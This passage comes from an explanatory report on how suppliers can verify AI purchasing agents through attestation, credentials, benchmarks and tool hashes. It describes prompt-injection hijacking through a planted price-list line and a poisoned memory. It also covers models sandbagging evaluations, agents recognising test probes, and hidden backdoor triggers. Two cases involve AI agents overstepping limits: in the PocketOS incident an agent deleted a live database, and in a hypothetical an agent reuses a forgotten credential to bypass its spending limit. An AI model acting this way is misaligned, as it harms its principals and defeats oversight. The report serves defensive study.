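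The difference between the replies matters to a supplier. A fix changes the processor's firmware version number in the attestation report, so the verifier can refuse machines that haven't installed it. Nothing in the report shows that a key has been stolen. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after somebody discovers the theft, and until then the forged reports pass every check. Both Omega and the analysis by Forough and colleagues exclude physical attacks of this sort from what they claim to prevent.

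The risk that physical tampering poses to the supplier depends on where the server is. In a large cloud company's data center, few people can get close enough to tamper with the hardware, and the hospital's staff are not among them. If the server is in the hospital's basement, the people with the easiest physical access work for the hospital, whose software the supplier is trying to check.

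## Checking what the agent is able to do

The supplier may now know that the order came from the hospital's agent, that the agent may spend $5,000, and that it runs the approved software, but the agent can still be bad at buying gloves. If the hospital needs 40 boxes and the agent mistakes a case of ten boxes for a single box, it orders 40 cases, or 400 boxes, for $3,600. The supplier would have to handle the return, so it has a reason to ask how well the agent does this job.

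The weakest evidence is the agent's own description of its skills. A test result signed by a third party is better. A test that runs inside a TEE is better still, because the supplier no longer has to trust the tester to report the result honestly. Since agents change, the strongest evidence comes from tests that continue after release. This ranking assumes that the tests are equally good. An honest examiner's report on glove orders would be worth more to the supplier than a perfectly attested score on a general knowledge quiz.

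### Skills in an agent card

Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that agents use to find and call one another, uses agent cards to declare what each agent can do. *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, gives a sample card for a weather agent. The card lists one skill, with an identifier, a sentence saying it looks up current conditions in cities, three tags, and an example question about London. Another agent that needs weather information can search for the tags and send its question. Nothing on the card shows how often the answers are right. Red Hat points out that A2A's designers meant these declarations for discovery and routing, not for enforcement.

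Signing the card would prove who wrote it, but the author is usually the agent's developer, who gains from a flattering description. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Trustwave, which found that a malicious agent could use its card to attract most of the available tasks without impersonating anyone. Honest developers can also be wrong about their agents. A developer who has tried a purchasing agent on three suppliers' catalogues may list "purchasing" as a skill, but the agent may fail on a fourth.

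### A signed benchmark score

In AgentDID, an outside issuer is supposed to test the agent's claims before signing a credential. The issuer sends the agent a fresh prompt and checks the answer for a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies the model. It also sends test queries to each tool the agent lists, then runs standard benchmarks suited to the agent's declared field.

Xu and colleagues include a sample of the resulting credential, which contains an invented score on AgentBench, a set of tasks for agents built on language models.

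| Field | Value in the sample | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A decentralized identifier | The score belongs to whoever controls this identifier's key |
| Rating system and version | AgentBench v0.2, version v0.2.1 | Which test the issuer used |
| Rating | 0.785 out of 1.000 | An overall result, equal to the plain average of the four scores below |
| ALFWorld, planning | 0.82 | Performance on household tasks in a text game |
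| WebShop, tool use | 0.75 | Performance in a simulated online shop |
| Operating system interaction | 0.68 | Performance at giving a computer commands |
| Lateral thinking | 0.89 | Performance on riddles |
| Report address | A web link | Where the issuer put the full results |
| Dataset hash | Begins e3b0c44 | Whether a given set of test questions is the one the issuer used |

The glove supplier is better off ignoring the 0.785 average, because the agent's riddle score raises it and has no bearing on the order. The shopping score is more relevant, but 0.75 could mean that the agent completed three out of four tasks or that it got partial credit on nearly all of them. The sample also doesn't give the number of tasks. If 0.75 is the share of tasks completed, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way for 20 tasks and less than 3 points for 1,000.

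The credential contains the address of the full report but no hash of it, so somebody could edit the report later without invalidating the issuer's signature. The dataset hash is evidently a placeholder, because the digits shown match the start of the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. The printed sample also has no issuer, signature or dates, although the procedure in the paper checks all three.

The most serious omission is that the credential ties the score to an identifier without listing the model, system prompt or tools used to earn it. If the hospital switches to a cheaper model in May, the agent keeps its identifier and can still present its March score. A reader can therefore conclude only that an issuer attributed this result to this key holder at some time in the past. That is useful if the supplier knows the issuer and the test resembles the supplier's own shop.

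Xu and colleagues acknowledge that credentials become outdated and add a "readiness probe", which an agent's counterpart can send just before they do business. In their example, the agent must summarize a text, look up the date with one tool, and compute the text's hash with another, all within a time limit. Passing shows that the agent is online and can call those tools. It is little evidence that the agent can read a unit of sale correctly, unless the supplier bases its own probe on a page of its catalogue. The paper's experiments measured credential size, delay and cost. Delays were a few seconds at most and blockchain fees were under a dollar, but the experiments did not test whether agents with higher scores did better work.

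Some capability credentials contain no test result. Li, Cai and Bai (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Participation Governance for Verifiable AI Agents in Open Digital Twin Ecosystems*, describe one in which a hospital authority certifies a clinic's agent for "Diabetes_Risk_Prediction", a term linked to a standard medical vocabulary. Software can check whether that term covers the role the agent is applying for, which it can't do with a free-text skill on a card. But the credential doesn't show how accurate the agent's predictions are. Li and colleagues call the check admission control and say it doesn't guarantee anything about the agent's recommendations.

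### Tests inside protected hardware

A benchmark credential depends on the issuer's honesty. The issuer may have run the test on a better model, dropped bad answers, or never run it. *Laminator* (Duddu, Jarvinen and colleagues, 2024) reduces this dependence with verifiable property cards, such as model cards backed by attestations. The training or testing program runs inside a TEE, which hashes the inputs and outputs and signs them together. A reader of the card can check that the specified model achieved the stated accuracy on the specified test set.

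Laminator keeps the whole computation inside one of Intel's SGX enclaves, which is impractical for large language models. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to protected virtual machines with Nvidia's H100 graphics processors. Training data can fill hundreds of gigabytes and has to stay on an ordinary disk, where whoever controls the host computer could alter it at any moment. The program therefore has to hash each record as it reads it. But training programs read records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would come out differently each time. *PAL\*M* instead uses an incremental multiset hash, which a program can update one record at a time and which gives the same value for the same records in any order.

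PAL\*M can attest a model's evaluation, fine-tuning or quantization, as well as a chat session, and it adds less than 11% to the running time of common operations. The party that checks the evidence doesn't need to contact the machine, so a model developer could request the evidence once and give copies to the hospital and all its suppliers. The design does not protect against physical attacks or side channels (leaks through timing or memory use), so an attacker who stole a key with a method like TEE.fail could sign a false test result as easily as a false software report.

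Property cards don't specify who writes the test. A developer who can see the questions can train the model on them, while an outside auditor who keeps the questions secret usually can't get access to the weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) runs the test inside a TEE, so the auditor doesn't have to reveal the questions to the developer and the developer doesn't have to reveal the weights to the auditor.

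1. The auditor and the developer each check that the TEE has started the agreed public software. The auditor then sends it the test program and questions in encrypted form, and the developer sends the encrypted weights.
2. The TEE hashes all of this material, runs the test and produces a single overall result.
3. It signs the hashes together with the result and publishes the statement in a public log.
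4. Later, another TEE loads a model to serve users. It compares the hash of the weights with the log and stops if they differ. With each answer, it signs a statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

An ordinary credential lacks the fourth step, which ties the score to the model that is answering now. If the hospital's agent used such a service, the hospital could tell whether the model company had replaced the audited model.

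Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a small Llama model of 8 billion parameters, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Because these enclaves can't use a graphics processor, the prototype produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Using ordinary processors multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave roughly doubled it again. The researchers expect protected graphics processors to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five, but they didn't test this.

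Limited memory also made it necessary to quantize the model. The quantized copy scored 51.4% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, while a more precise copy, running on a graphics processor with a different context size, scored 58.9%. The protocol lets a developer have a quantized copy audited and then serve the full model, with a signed record that one was made from the other. That record is accurate, but a user of the full model would see the quantized copy's audit result, and the two models' scores can differ.

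These systems prove that a test ran on a given model and gave a given result, but not that it was a good test. With attestable audits, the supplier sees only a hash of the secret questions and has to rely on the auditor for their quality. The attestation also covers only the model. The hospital's purchasing agent includes a prompt, a harness and tools as well, and any of these could make it confuse cases with boxes.

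*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes testing the agent itself. It describes a registry of agents, tools and services. An agent's creator states what the agent can do and picks matching formal conditions for success, called "predicates", from a library. The agent then performs a dummy task inside a TEE, and several verifiers check the record of the run against the predicates. If the verifiers agree, the registry stores the proof on a blockchain. Registrations must be renewed periodically, which limits how old a result can get.

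TessIndex tests agents closer to the way the supplier will encounter them, but the creator chooses the conditions and can choose easy ones. Goenka and colleagues want to verify, among other claims, that a tool is secure against attack, which no single dummy task could establish. They report no experiments, and they leave to future work both performance measurements and a study of attacks such as fake capability claims and the reuse of expired attestations.

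### When the tools change

Suppose an issuer tests the hospital's agent in March, and the agent does well. In June, somebody adds a tool that converts cases to boxes, and the tool has a bug. The agent's key, name and certificate haven't changed, so the supplier still sees an agent with a good test result.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes how, under existing identity schemes, an agent can gain new abilities while its certificate stays valid. In the paper's example, an agent certified to write and test code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Hashing the agent's program doesn't necessarily reveal the change, because an agent can discover new tools while it runs, without any change to the program file.

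His remedy puts a hash of the complete tool set in the certificate. For each tool $i$, the issuer records an identifier, a version, a hash $h_i$ of the tool's code and its permissions $P_i$. It puts the entries in a standard order and hashes the whole list:

$$H_{\text{cert}} = \mathrm{SHA\text{-}256}\big(\{(\mathrm{id}_i, \mathrm{version}_i, h_i, P_i)\}\big)$$

When the agent later requests access, the verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools. If the result differs from $H_{\text{cert}}$, the verifier refuses, and a person or organization has to authorize the new set of tools. The hash excludes conversations and saved preferences, so the agent doesn't need a new certificate for every message.

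Zhou tested this in a chain of five agents that used Anthropic's Claude models to carry out research tasks. His framework caught all seven of the attacks he staged, while standard OAuth and an ordinary activity log caught none. The tool check caught two of them, an added tool and a tool with altered code. Other parts of the framework caught the rest, including a substituted model and a forged delegation. The framework raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack, and it added about 10 milliseconds to runs of about a minute.

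The overhead figure is reassuring. The seven caught attacks are weaker evidence, because Zhou designed both the attacks and the defense, and each attack broke a rule that the framework explicitly checks. When outside text poisoned an agent's knowledge, the framework could help trace the source afterward but did not block the attack.

The tool check also has several gaps. For closed-source tools, the certificate contains only a hash of the public description, so the provider can change the underlying code without changing the hash. Zhou suggests approving version ranges for some tools to avoid constantly issuing certificates, but this lets minor updates through unexamined. A tool that runs arbitrary code has a fixed hash, but nobody can predict from the hash what code the agent will run.

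The verifier also needs an accurate list of the agent's current tools. If the hospital's harness supplies the list, an intruder who controls the harness can leave out the new tool. A proxy between the agent and its tools, which Zhou built for one of his demonstrations, can observe the calls directly.

As with other software, a matching hash doesn't show that the approved tools are any good. Red Hat cites a 2026 audit in which 12% of the skills on the marketplace for OpenClaw agents were malicious, and a certificate could include the hash of any of them. The tool hash would be most useful for judging ability if it appeared next to a benchmark score. The supplier could then accept the score from March only while the agent still had the same tools as in March. AgentDID's sample credential has no field for this.

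### Comparing declared skills with observed ones

Retesting is the more direct way to deal with change. AgentTrust, an open-source tool from Red Hat, reads an agent's card and generates test messages from it. For the weather agent, some messages fall within the declared skill, such as a question about the weather in Paris, while others are clearly outside it, such as a request to schedule a meeting. The most informative messages are near misses, such as a question about how much snow Boston had last winter, which is about weather but asks for historical totals instead of current conditions. For the hospital's agent, a request to cancel last week's glove order might be a useful near miss.

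A language model grades each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it keeps to the declared skill. If AgentTrust has access to the agent's internal logs, it also checks which tools the agent used. Its baseline is the set of tools the agent calls on in-scope questions, and a language model judges whether each of those tools fits a declared skill. If the agent uses a declared tool on a request it should have refused, that reply loses half its score. A single use of an undeclared tool reduces the agent's overall trust score to zero.

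Red Hat says violations cluster around the near misses. In one example, a user asks for hiking trails near Denver, and the weather agent fetches the forecast but also recommends trails. The pattern is plausible, but the post doesn't give the number of agents tested, the number of violations, or how often the grader was wrong. Red Hat acknowledges that a language model grading another may share its mistakes, and that a dishonest agent could learn to write replies the grader rates well. AgentTrust handles only single exchanges so far. Normal behavior is also hard to establish for an agent with dozens of tools, some of which it rarely uses.

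The supplier could send such probes from outside, but only the hospital or its software vendor can provide the logs. AgentTrust is also designed mainly to test whether an agent stays within its description, so an agent that uses the right ordering tool but mistakes a case for a box could still score highly.

### What a clean test record can establish

Any of these tests examines a sample of what the agent will do. Suppose the hospital gives its agent 300 test orders and the agent gets every one right. Let $p$ be the share of such orders that it would get wrong in the long run. If the tests are independent, the probability of 300 correct orders in a row is

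$$(1-p)^{300}$$

An agent that fails 1% of the time has a probability of $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$ of passing 300 independent tests without a failure, and the probability is lower for an agent that fails more often. If an agent passes all 300, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%.

For any number $n$ of clean runs, the limit follows from setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

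$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For Zhou's 90 runs without a false alarm, it gives 3/90, or 3.3%, which is the upper limit he reports on the false alarm rate. For a single clean run, as in TessIndex's dummy task, the exact formula gives 95%, so one success rules out, at this level of confidence, only agents that fail more than 95% of the time.

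A limit of 1% may be good enough for an agent that places two orders a week. It is less comforting for a supplier that deals with thousands of agents, because faults much rarer than that can easily escape the test. Suppose a particular phrase in a product description makes the agent order the wrong quantity, and the phrase occurs in one catalogue page in 10,000. The probability that 300 randomly chosen test pages all miss it is

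$$0.9999^{300} \approx 0.970$$

so the fault goes unnoticed about 97% of the time. A tester would need around 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of triggering it. At a minute each, the length of a run in Zhou's experiment, that takes 500 hours. A supplier that receives 2,000 orders a day from agents with this fault would meet it about every five days.

The calculation also assumes that the test orders resemble the real ones. Three hundred variations on one catalogue page are closer to one test than to 300, and results from one supplier's catalogue may not carry over to another's. The assumption also fails when an attacker knows a phrase that confuses the agent. The attacker can put that phrase on every page the agent reads, so that a fault that appeared once in 10,000 random pages appears every time.

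Testers can sometimes detect more by comparing a model with a reference version. Zhou trained hidden triggers into three open models and compared their answers to ordinary prompts with the originals' answers. Ten prompts without the trigger were enough to detect about 99% of the alterations, because the training had changed the models' normal answers too. But he acknowledges that more careful methods of planting a trigger might leave fewer traces. Some unaltered models also give very different answers from one run to the next. When he repeated prompts to nine commercial and open models with randomness set to zero, the average share of matching characters ranged from 99% for the most consistent model to 17% for the least. And comparison can't reveal a fault that the original already has.

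### Ability and disposition

Even a perfect test of an agent's abilities would not measure its disposition, meaning its tendency to use or withhold those abilities as its principal intended.

Red Hat's weather agent has a working tool for current conditions and has used it correctly on similar questions. Yet when asked about the weather in Tokyo, it sometimes answers from what its model learned in training and describes the city's general climate. In another case, the agent politely refuses a request outside its field, and a tester who read only the reply would give it a good grade, but the logs show that it had already called tools not listed on its card.

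A poor result can mislead too. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that intentionally underperform during evaluations. This hardly matters for buying gloves, where a low score loses the developer business, but it matters more when a regulator wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous, because a low score then suggests the model is safe. A TEE would sign such a score even if the hardware and protocol worked correctly, since the model did give those answers.

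Recognizable tests make it easier for an agent to behave differently when someone is checking. AgentDID's sample probe has a fixed template with its own identifier. A dishonest developer could write a few lines of code to spot the template and send those requests to a better model. Tests that look like ordinary orders are harder to spot, but a supplier that uses them needs a way to place orders that it won't ship or bill.

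Greater ability doesn't give an agent a better disposition. An agent that reads every unit of sale correctly will also read the false minimum of 550 boxes correctly, and may fill in the order without a mistake.

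## Why valid credentials do not show what an agent is doing

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent passes all the supplier's checks on its key, token, software and test record, then orders 550 boxes of gloves for a storeroom that needs 400. The order is wrong even though nobody forged anything and no issuer made a mistake, because the checks don't cover everything it depends on.

### From the check to the order

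Call the time of the supplier's last check $t_0$ and the time of the order $t_1$. The argument has four steps.

1. A credential records facts that were already settled at $t_0$, such as who owns a key, how much the purchasing office allows, which program the server loaded, or how the agent did on a test in March.
2. The order at $t_1$ also depends on what the agent read after $t_0$, because the model chooses each step from all the text in its input.
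3. Two runs can start with the same credentials and then read different text.
4. The two runs can therefore place different orders, and a supplier that looks only at the credentials cannot tell which order the hospital wanted.

In symbols, let $s$ be the agent's state at $t_0$, let $r$ be the text it reads afterward, and let $\varepsilon$ be the element of chance in the model's output. The credentials $c$ depend only on the state, while the action $a$ depends on all three:

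$$c = g(s), \qquad a = f(s, r, \varepsilon)$$

Nobody can work out what an agent is doing from its credentials alone, however strong the cryptography that protects them. The credentials can rule out some actions, such as any order above $5,000, but they still allow a great many orders that cost less, and the hospital wants very few of those.

Suppose the hospital starts two copies of its agent at 9:00, one for each of its buildings. Each building needs 400 boxes. Both copies look up the supplier's terms in a price list on a comparison website, but somebody adds a line to the list between the two visits.

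| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials at 9:00 | Valid, up to $5,000 per order | The same |
| Harness, model and system prompt | Approved versions | The same |
| Price list at 9:01 | $9 a box | $9 a box, plus a line claiming a minimum order of 550 boxes |
| Order at 9:02 | 400 boxes for $3,600 | 550 boxes for $4,950 |
| Supplier's checks | Pass | Pass |

The second copy has become a hijacked authorized agent, meaning that it has valid credentials but is carrying out an attacker's instructions. The supplier cannot tell this from the two orders, because a bigger second building would also explain the difference between them.

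This problem is only partly specific to agents, because any program's output depends on its input. Engineers encountered an older form of it well before anyone connected a language model to an ordering system.

### The check-to-use gap in trusted computing

Measured boot records a hash of each program when the computer loads it. Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues pointed out in *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (2008) that the security chip may sign a statement based on this hash much later, after the program in memory has changed. TOCTOU stands for "time of check, time of use" and refers to the gap between the two.

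Researchers demonstrated the problem with a small login program. After the computer had loaded and measured the program, they changed a single instruction in its password check, and it accepted wrong passwords. The chip still held the original measurement. When they reversed the change, the program in memory looked untouched again, so a later measurement would not have revealed the tampering.

The demonstration assumed that the attacker had already found a flaw in the operating system. Bratus and colleagues note that carefully constructed input to the program itself could have a similar effect. They also describe certificate authority software that has the chip release the signing key only if the measurements match. An attacker who altered the program while it was running could use the key anyway, because the measurements would still match. The gap between check and use can therefore affect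 credential issuers as well as the agents that present credentials.

Their remedy was to make the chip detect changes to measured memory. They built a prototype on Xen, a program that runs virtual machines and can intercept attempts to change memory. This suits a login program, whose instructions should stay the same while it runs. But the purchasing agent's input is supposed to change, so it is normal for a price list to appear in memory. A monitor could report that new text had arrived, but it would have to interpret the text to determine whether it was cause for concern.

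### Text that works as an instruction

An attacker has to find a bug in the login program to change its behavior through its input, but doesn't need one to change the purchasing agent's behavior, because the model may treat any line in the price list as an instruction.

A conventional ordering script written to read the minimum order from a column in the price list would also act on a false number there. But no text in that column could make the script do something its programmer never wrote, such as email the supplier. The language-model agent can do anything its tools allow, and like the confused deputy at Tymshare, it does so with its own legitimate authority.

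*Who Governs the Machine?* adds that a series of individually authorized steps can produce a result that no authorization decision covered. Suppose the hospital's agent may read the stock database and write notes to suppliers on its orders, and the price list contains an instruction for purchasing agents to include current stock levels "for faster delivery". The agent looks up the stock and writes in the note that the hospital will run out of gloves on Thursday, so the supplier could charge more. The hospital approved both the reading and the writing, but it never approved telling suppliers that it was running out of gloves.

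Chance makes matters worse. Otsuka and colleagues stress that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so a third copy of the agent might read the altered price list and correctly order 400 boxes. This makes a hijacking hard to reproduce. Suppose the added line works on only 2% of visits. A hospital that tests its agent on the page once will probably see nothing wrong. If 50 agents visit and their responses are independent, the probability that at least one obeys is

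$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

and the attacker pays nothing for the 49 or 50 that don't.

Otsuka and colleagues call it a category error to assume that a cryptographically correct result is also correct in meaning. In their example, a hijacked agent copies sensitive data out of a database and can still prove flawlessly that it had permission to open that database. They suspect that cryptography may never be able to prove an agent's intent. The supplier needs to know only whether the hospital wants 550 boxes, which is easier to establish than what went on inside the model. It could telephone the hospital to check, but doing so for every order would remove most of the benefit of automated ordering.

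### Three causes of an unwanted order

An agent with valid credentials may act against its principal's wishes because an attacker has hijacked it, it has made a mistake, or it is pursuing a goal that nobody set. The supplier sees the same order for 550 boxes in each case. The causes differ in whose goal the agent is pursuing, and this affects what would have prevented the order.

A hijacked agent pursues the attacker's goal. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a hijacking in a test environment where a coordinating agent assigned work to several others. The user wanted to make one file read-only, but the researchers had planted a false memory with an instruction to let anyone change a different file, which held configuration settings. The first agent did the requested job correctly. The coordinator sent a second agent to check the work, and that agent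 followed the planted memory, let anyone change the configuration file, and reported that all was well. The coordinator accepted the report without looking at the file.

This experiment shows that a hijacking can pass through a layer of checking, but not how often hijackings succeed in practice. According to Enterprise Security Tech, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners includes scenarios in which compromised agents approve payments or modify contracts while appearing legitimate in the audit logs.

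An agent makes an honest error when it pursues its principal's goal but gets something wrong. PocketOS, an American company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its main database this way in April 2026. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports founder Jeremy Crane's account. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

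The agent used access that allowed deletion but that Crane called "completely unrelated" to its task. The deleted volume held both the live customer database and the latest backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system required no confirmation. The newest backup Crane could recover at the time was three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. According to PC Gamer, the incident ended well with Railway's help.

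Railway's system had received a valid credential with permission to delete, so an identity check would have found no problem. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had broken the rules it was given. A language model can write a plausible account of its mistakes without reliable access to their causes, so what the press called a confession may not explain why the agent acted as it did. Crane's description of the events is better evidence, though he is a party to the dispute over who was at fault.

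The PocketOS case nearly falls under the remaining cause, the pursuit of a goal that nobody set. The agent's overall aim, to get the staging environment working, came from its principal, so "error" seems the better word. But nobody had asked it to delete anything or to use a credential from elsewhere. NIST warns that agents with broad instructions may try many routes to a goal, and that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may exploit a vulnerability or pick up an orphaned credential, one that still works although its owner has forgotten it.

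Suppose a hospital tells an agent to keep its storeroom full. The agent reaches its spending limit, finds the radiology department's old key in a log file, and uses it to place another order, which looks to the supplier like a valid order from radiology. Nobody has planted instructions in the text the agent reads, and the agent hasn't misread anything. It has started to treat the spending limit as an obstacle, which nobody at the hospital told it to do.

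The distinction matters most for prevention. Removing hidden text from price lists might have stopped the hijacked agent from ordering 550 boxes, but it would not have helped PocketOS. Better training in units of sale would reduce errors but not hijackings. Credentials with less authority help somewhat in all three cases.

### An agent that judges other agents by their labels

The supplier's ordering system may itself run on a language model, which then decides how much weight to give an identity. Mao and colleagues built a benchmark called TrustFork to study a similar decision inside a team of agents. An orchestrator, the agent in charge, divides a job among four subagents. It can't change any files itself, so every change goes through a subagent it has chosen.

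The orchestrator receives a label for each subagent. Depending on the task, the label may give the subagent's model, its tier ("frontier" or "efficient"), or whether it shares the orchestrator's model family. Some labels are false. One of the four subagents has a private instruction that makes it risky, and the other three work for the user.

The benchmark has 30 scenarios, such as a malicious plug-in or a poisoned memory. Combining each scenario with seven ways of labeling the subagents, three kinds of risky instruction and three rules about how many subagents to consult gives 1,890 tasks. Mao and colleagues tested 16 systems on these tasks, each a combination of an orchestrator model and a harness. Of the 30,240 runs attempted, 27,826 were valid, meaning that the orchestrator had consulted the required number of subagents.

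Orchestrators acted on the risky subagent's response 72.0% of the time on average even when another subagent contradicted it, with a range of 48.0% to 100% across systems. The average gives each system equal weight, however many contradictions it met. Contradictions were fairly uncommon. When the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any response. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, less than 3% of the valid runs, so the 72.0% average seems to describe a small part of the data.

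The labels appear to have had a large effect. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. However, in the paired examples the paper describes, the set of models behind the labels also changes, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

Consulting more subagents was of limited help. When the orchestrator heard from all four and one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%. If the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, the risk carried through in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% if it did so later. Once a subagent had completed a harmful action, the damage remained in 96.1% of cases.

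The three kinds of risky instruction roughly match the three causes of unwanted behavior. Among the tasks in which a subagent gave unsafe advice, the risk carried through in 29.2% when the subagent was following an attack, 26.2% when it was ignoring risks, and 23.9% when it was trying to gain authority. The similar figures suggest that an orchestrator that trusts a misbehaving subagent faces a similar risk whatever the cause. Because the researchers had told the subagent to misbehave, the figures do not measure how often prompt injection, such as a poisoned page, makes a well-behaved agent misbehave.

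### Proving that the labels are true

To keep false labels from misleading an orchestrator, Mao and colleagues tried verifying the labels, one of three defenses they tested. They used a single orchestrator model, Minimax-M3, under three harnesses. A program checked each subagent against a trusted list of the company and model behind it, rejected any that didn't match, and gave the orchestrator an attestation for each one that did.

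The other defenses were to hide the labels altogether and to require a fresh check of the evidence before each change to the files. Another language model scored the harm in each run's final state from 0 to 100, with higher scores for worse harm.

| Harness | No defense | Labels attested | Labels hidden | Check before each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 | 17.7 |
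| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 21.6 |

Attestation raised the harm score under all three harnesses, by more than a third under OpenCode but by too little to mean much under OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues explain that attestation leaves the label in place and makes it more credible. This fits the design of the test, in which the program checked only the company and the model. A risky subagent could pass because it really was the model on its label and the program did not check its private instruction.

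The evidence against attestation is weaker than the harm scores alone suggest. Under OpenCode and Pi, the subagents responded more safely with attested labels, and the orchestrator recognized risks better. Hiding the labels improved 20 of the 24 scores (eight measures under each of three harnesses), but it too raised final harm under OpenCode and Pi. The experiment used only one orchestrator model, so the results may not hold for others.

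Still, the result should worry a supplier that plans to relax its rules for verified agents. If it waives its usual limit on large orders whenever the identity checks pass, a hijacked agent from a real hospital can place larger orders than an unverified agent can.

### Shorter, fresher and narrower credentials

Issuing tokens that expire sooner shortens the interval from $t_0$ to $t_1$, but this is a weak safeguard because a hijacked agent needs very little time to act. The second copy of the purchasing agent read the price list and ordered within two minutes of its check, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Automatic renewal weakens the safeguard further, as it did with the 200 small orders.

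Withdrawing access can be faster than waiting for it to expire. Otsuka and colleagues describe the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, in which the server that manages access notifies subscribed services as soon as it decides to withdraw access. The supplier could then refuse the next order within moments. But someone must first notice that the orders are wrong, and if the agent places a single order for 550 boxes, the hospital has no sign of the error until the delivery arrives.

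The supplier could also ask for a new attestation with every order. Ideally, the server would measure all its software at the moment the agent places the order, so that $t_0$ and $t_1$ are the same. The supplier would then find out if an intruder had edited the harness. But both copies of the purchasing agent would pass, because both run exactly the approved software. The main problem in detecting a hijacking through text is therefore that the measurement leaves out that text, not that the interval is too long.

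One response is to measure the text too. A hash of the system prompt is the same for both copies, but if the harness also hashes every page it reads, the supplier can tell the two runs apart. This answers the strict form of the argument, because the runs no longer have identical credentials.

It leaves the supplier with two hashes and no way to tell which one is bad. Unlike approved software, price lists have no reference values, and a legitimate price change alters the hash just as an attack does. Suppliers could sign their own price lists, and the hospital's harness could reject unsigned ones. That would have kept out the line on the comparison website, but it would not keep out an instruction in a customer review if the supplier had copied the review onto its page and signed the whole page. A signature also would not make the model's response to the text predictable.

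The best reply is to give the agent less authority, because then nobody has to predict why it will go wrong. SpruceID, which sells digital identity software, compares prompt injection to holding up a photograph or mask to fool face recognition. Designers of face recognition systems expect such attempts and use several layers of protection. SpruceID argues that a well-made limit on an agent's authority similarly restricts the damage even after an injection has succeeded.

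A credential that worked only in the staging environment could not have deleted PocketOS's live database. *Who Governs the Machine?* goes further and recommends just-in-time access, which an agent receives for one task and loses when the task ends, and zero standing privilege, under which an agent has a credential only while it needs one. Ideally, an agent that searched for other credentials would then find none.

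With this method, the hospital can fix the product, supplier and address in advance, but it relies on the agent to work out the quantity. The agent needs that discretion to be useful, and a hijacked agent has it too, so better engineering won't remove this weakness. NIST's warning about escalation also applies, because restrictions hold only if the agent has no way around them.

### Identity as a foundation

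Identity checks are still useful. NIST calls existing identity standards the foundation for future agent protocols, mainly on grounds of accountability. With shared credentials, the hospital could deny an order it had placed, or be unable to show that it hadn't placed one. In finance and health care, parties often need non-repudiation, meaning that someone who made a transaction cannot later plausibly deny it.

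Two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, made a similar case in comments to NIST. According to Kotz, they said that when an agent fails, organizations must be able to reconstruct what happened and assign responsibility, whether the cause was a compromised identity, a misconfiguration or an agent that exceeded its authority. They want records that clearly separate what a person intended from what the agent did, which is what the hospital and the supplier would argue about in the order for 550 boxes.

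Identity also makes it possible to stop an agent. If each copy has its own credentials, the hospital can cut off one while the other keeps ordering gloves. If an agent were anonymous, the supplier would have nobody to call and no name to block.

Valid credentials also make it possible to assign liability by contract, even though they don't ensure that an order is correct. The supplier can ship $4,950 worth of gloves to a stranger's agent only if it is paid in advance, but it can extend credit to a hospital that has signed a contract. The contract can set out who pays for a hijacked order, but the supplier can hold the hospital to it only if it can show whose agent placed the order.

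Otsuka and colleagues, who are much more pessimistic than NIST about existing standards, describe a valid credential as necessary but not sufficient. NIST could accept that without changing its advice. In practice, they disagree about what to fund next. NIST's priority seems right for a company whose agents run on shared keys, because without separate identities the company can't investigate or stop anything. A hospital that already has per-copy credentials and narrow limits gains little from a fourth signature on the same order.

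Attribution also has a weakness when an agent is hijacked. The supplier's records correctly show that the hospital's agent ordered 550 boxes, but they lead to the hospital, which is a victim, rather than to whoever edited the price list. Tracing that person, or even showing that the edit caused the order, requires a record of what the agent read and did between 9:00 and 9:02. The hospital is best placed to keep that record, and it also has a reason to if the contract makes it pay for hijacked orders.

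## Gathering evidence of what the agent does

If the hospital and the supplier argue about the order for 550 boxes, the best evidence would be a record of what the agent read and did between 9:00 and 9:02. The hospital can easily write such a log, but it can also easily edit it, and it has a motive to do so because it may have to pay for the gloves. For almost thirty years, researchers have been looking for ways to make records that people can check without trusting the record-keeper.

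### Execution traces for mobile agents

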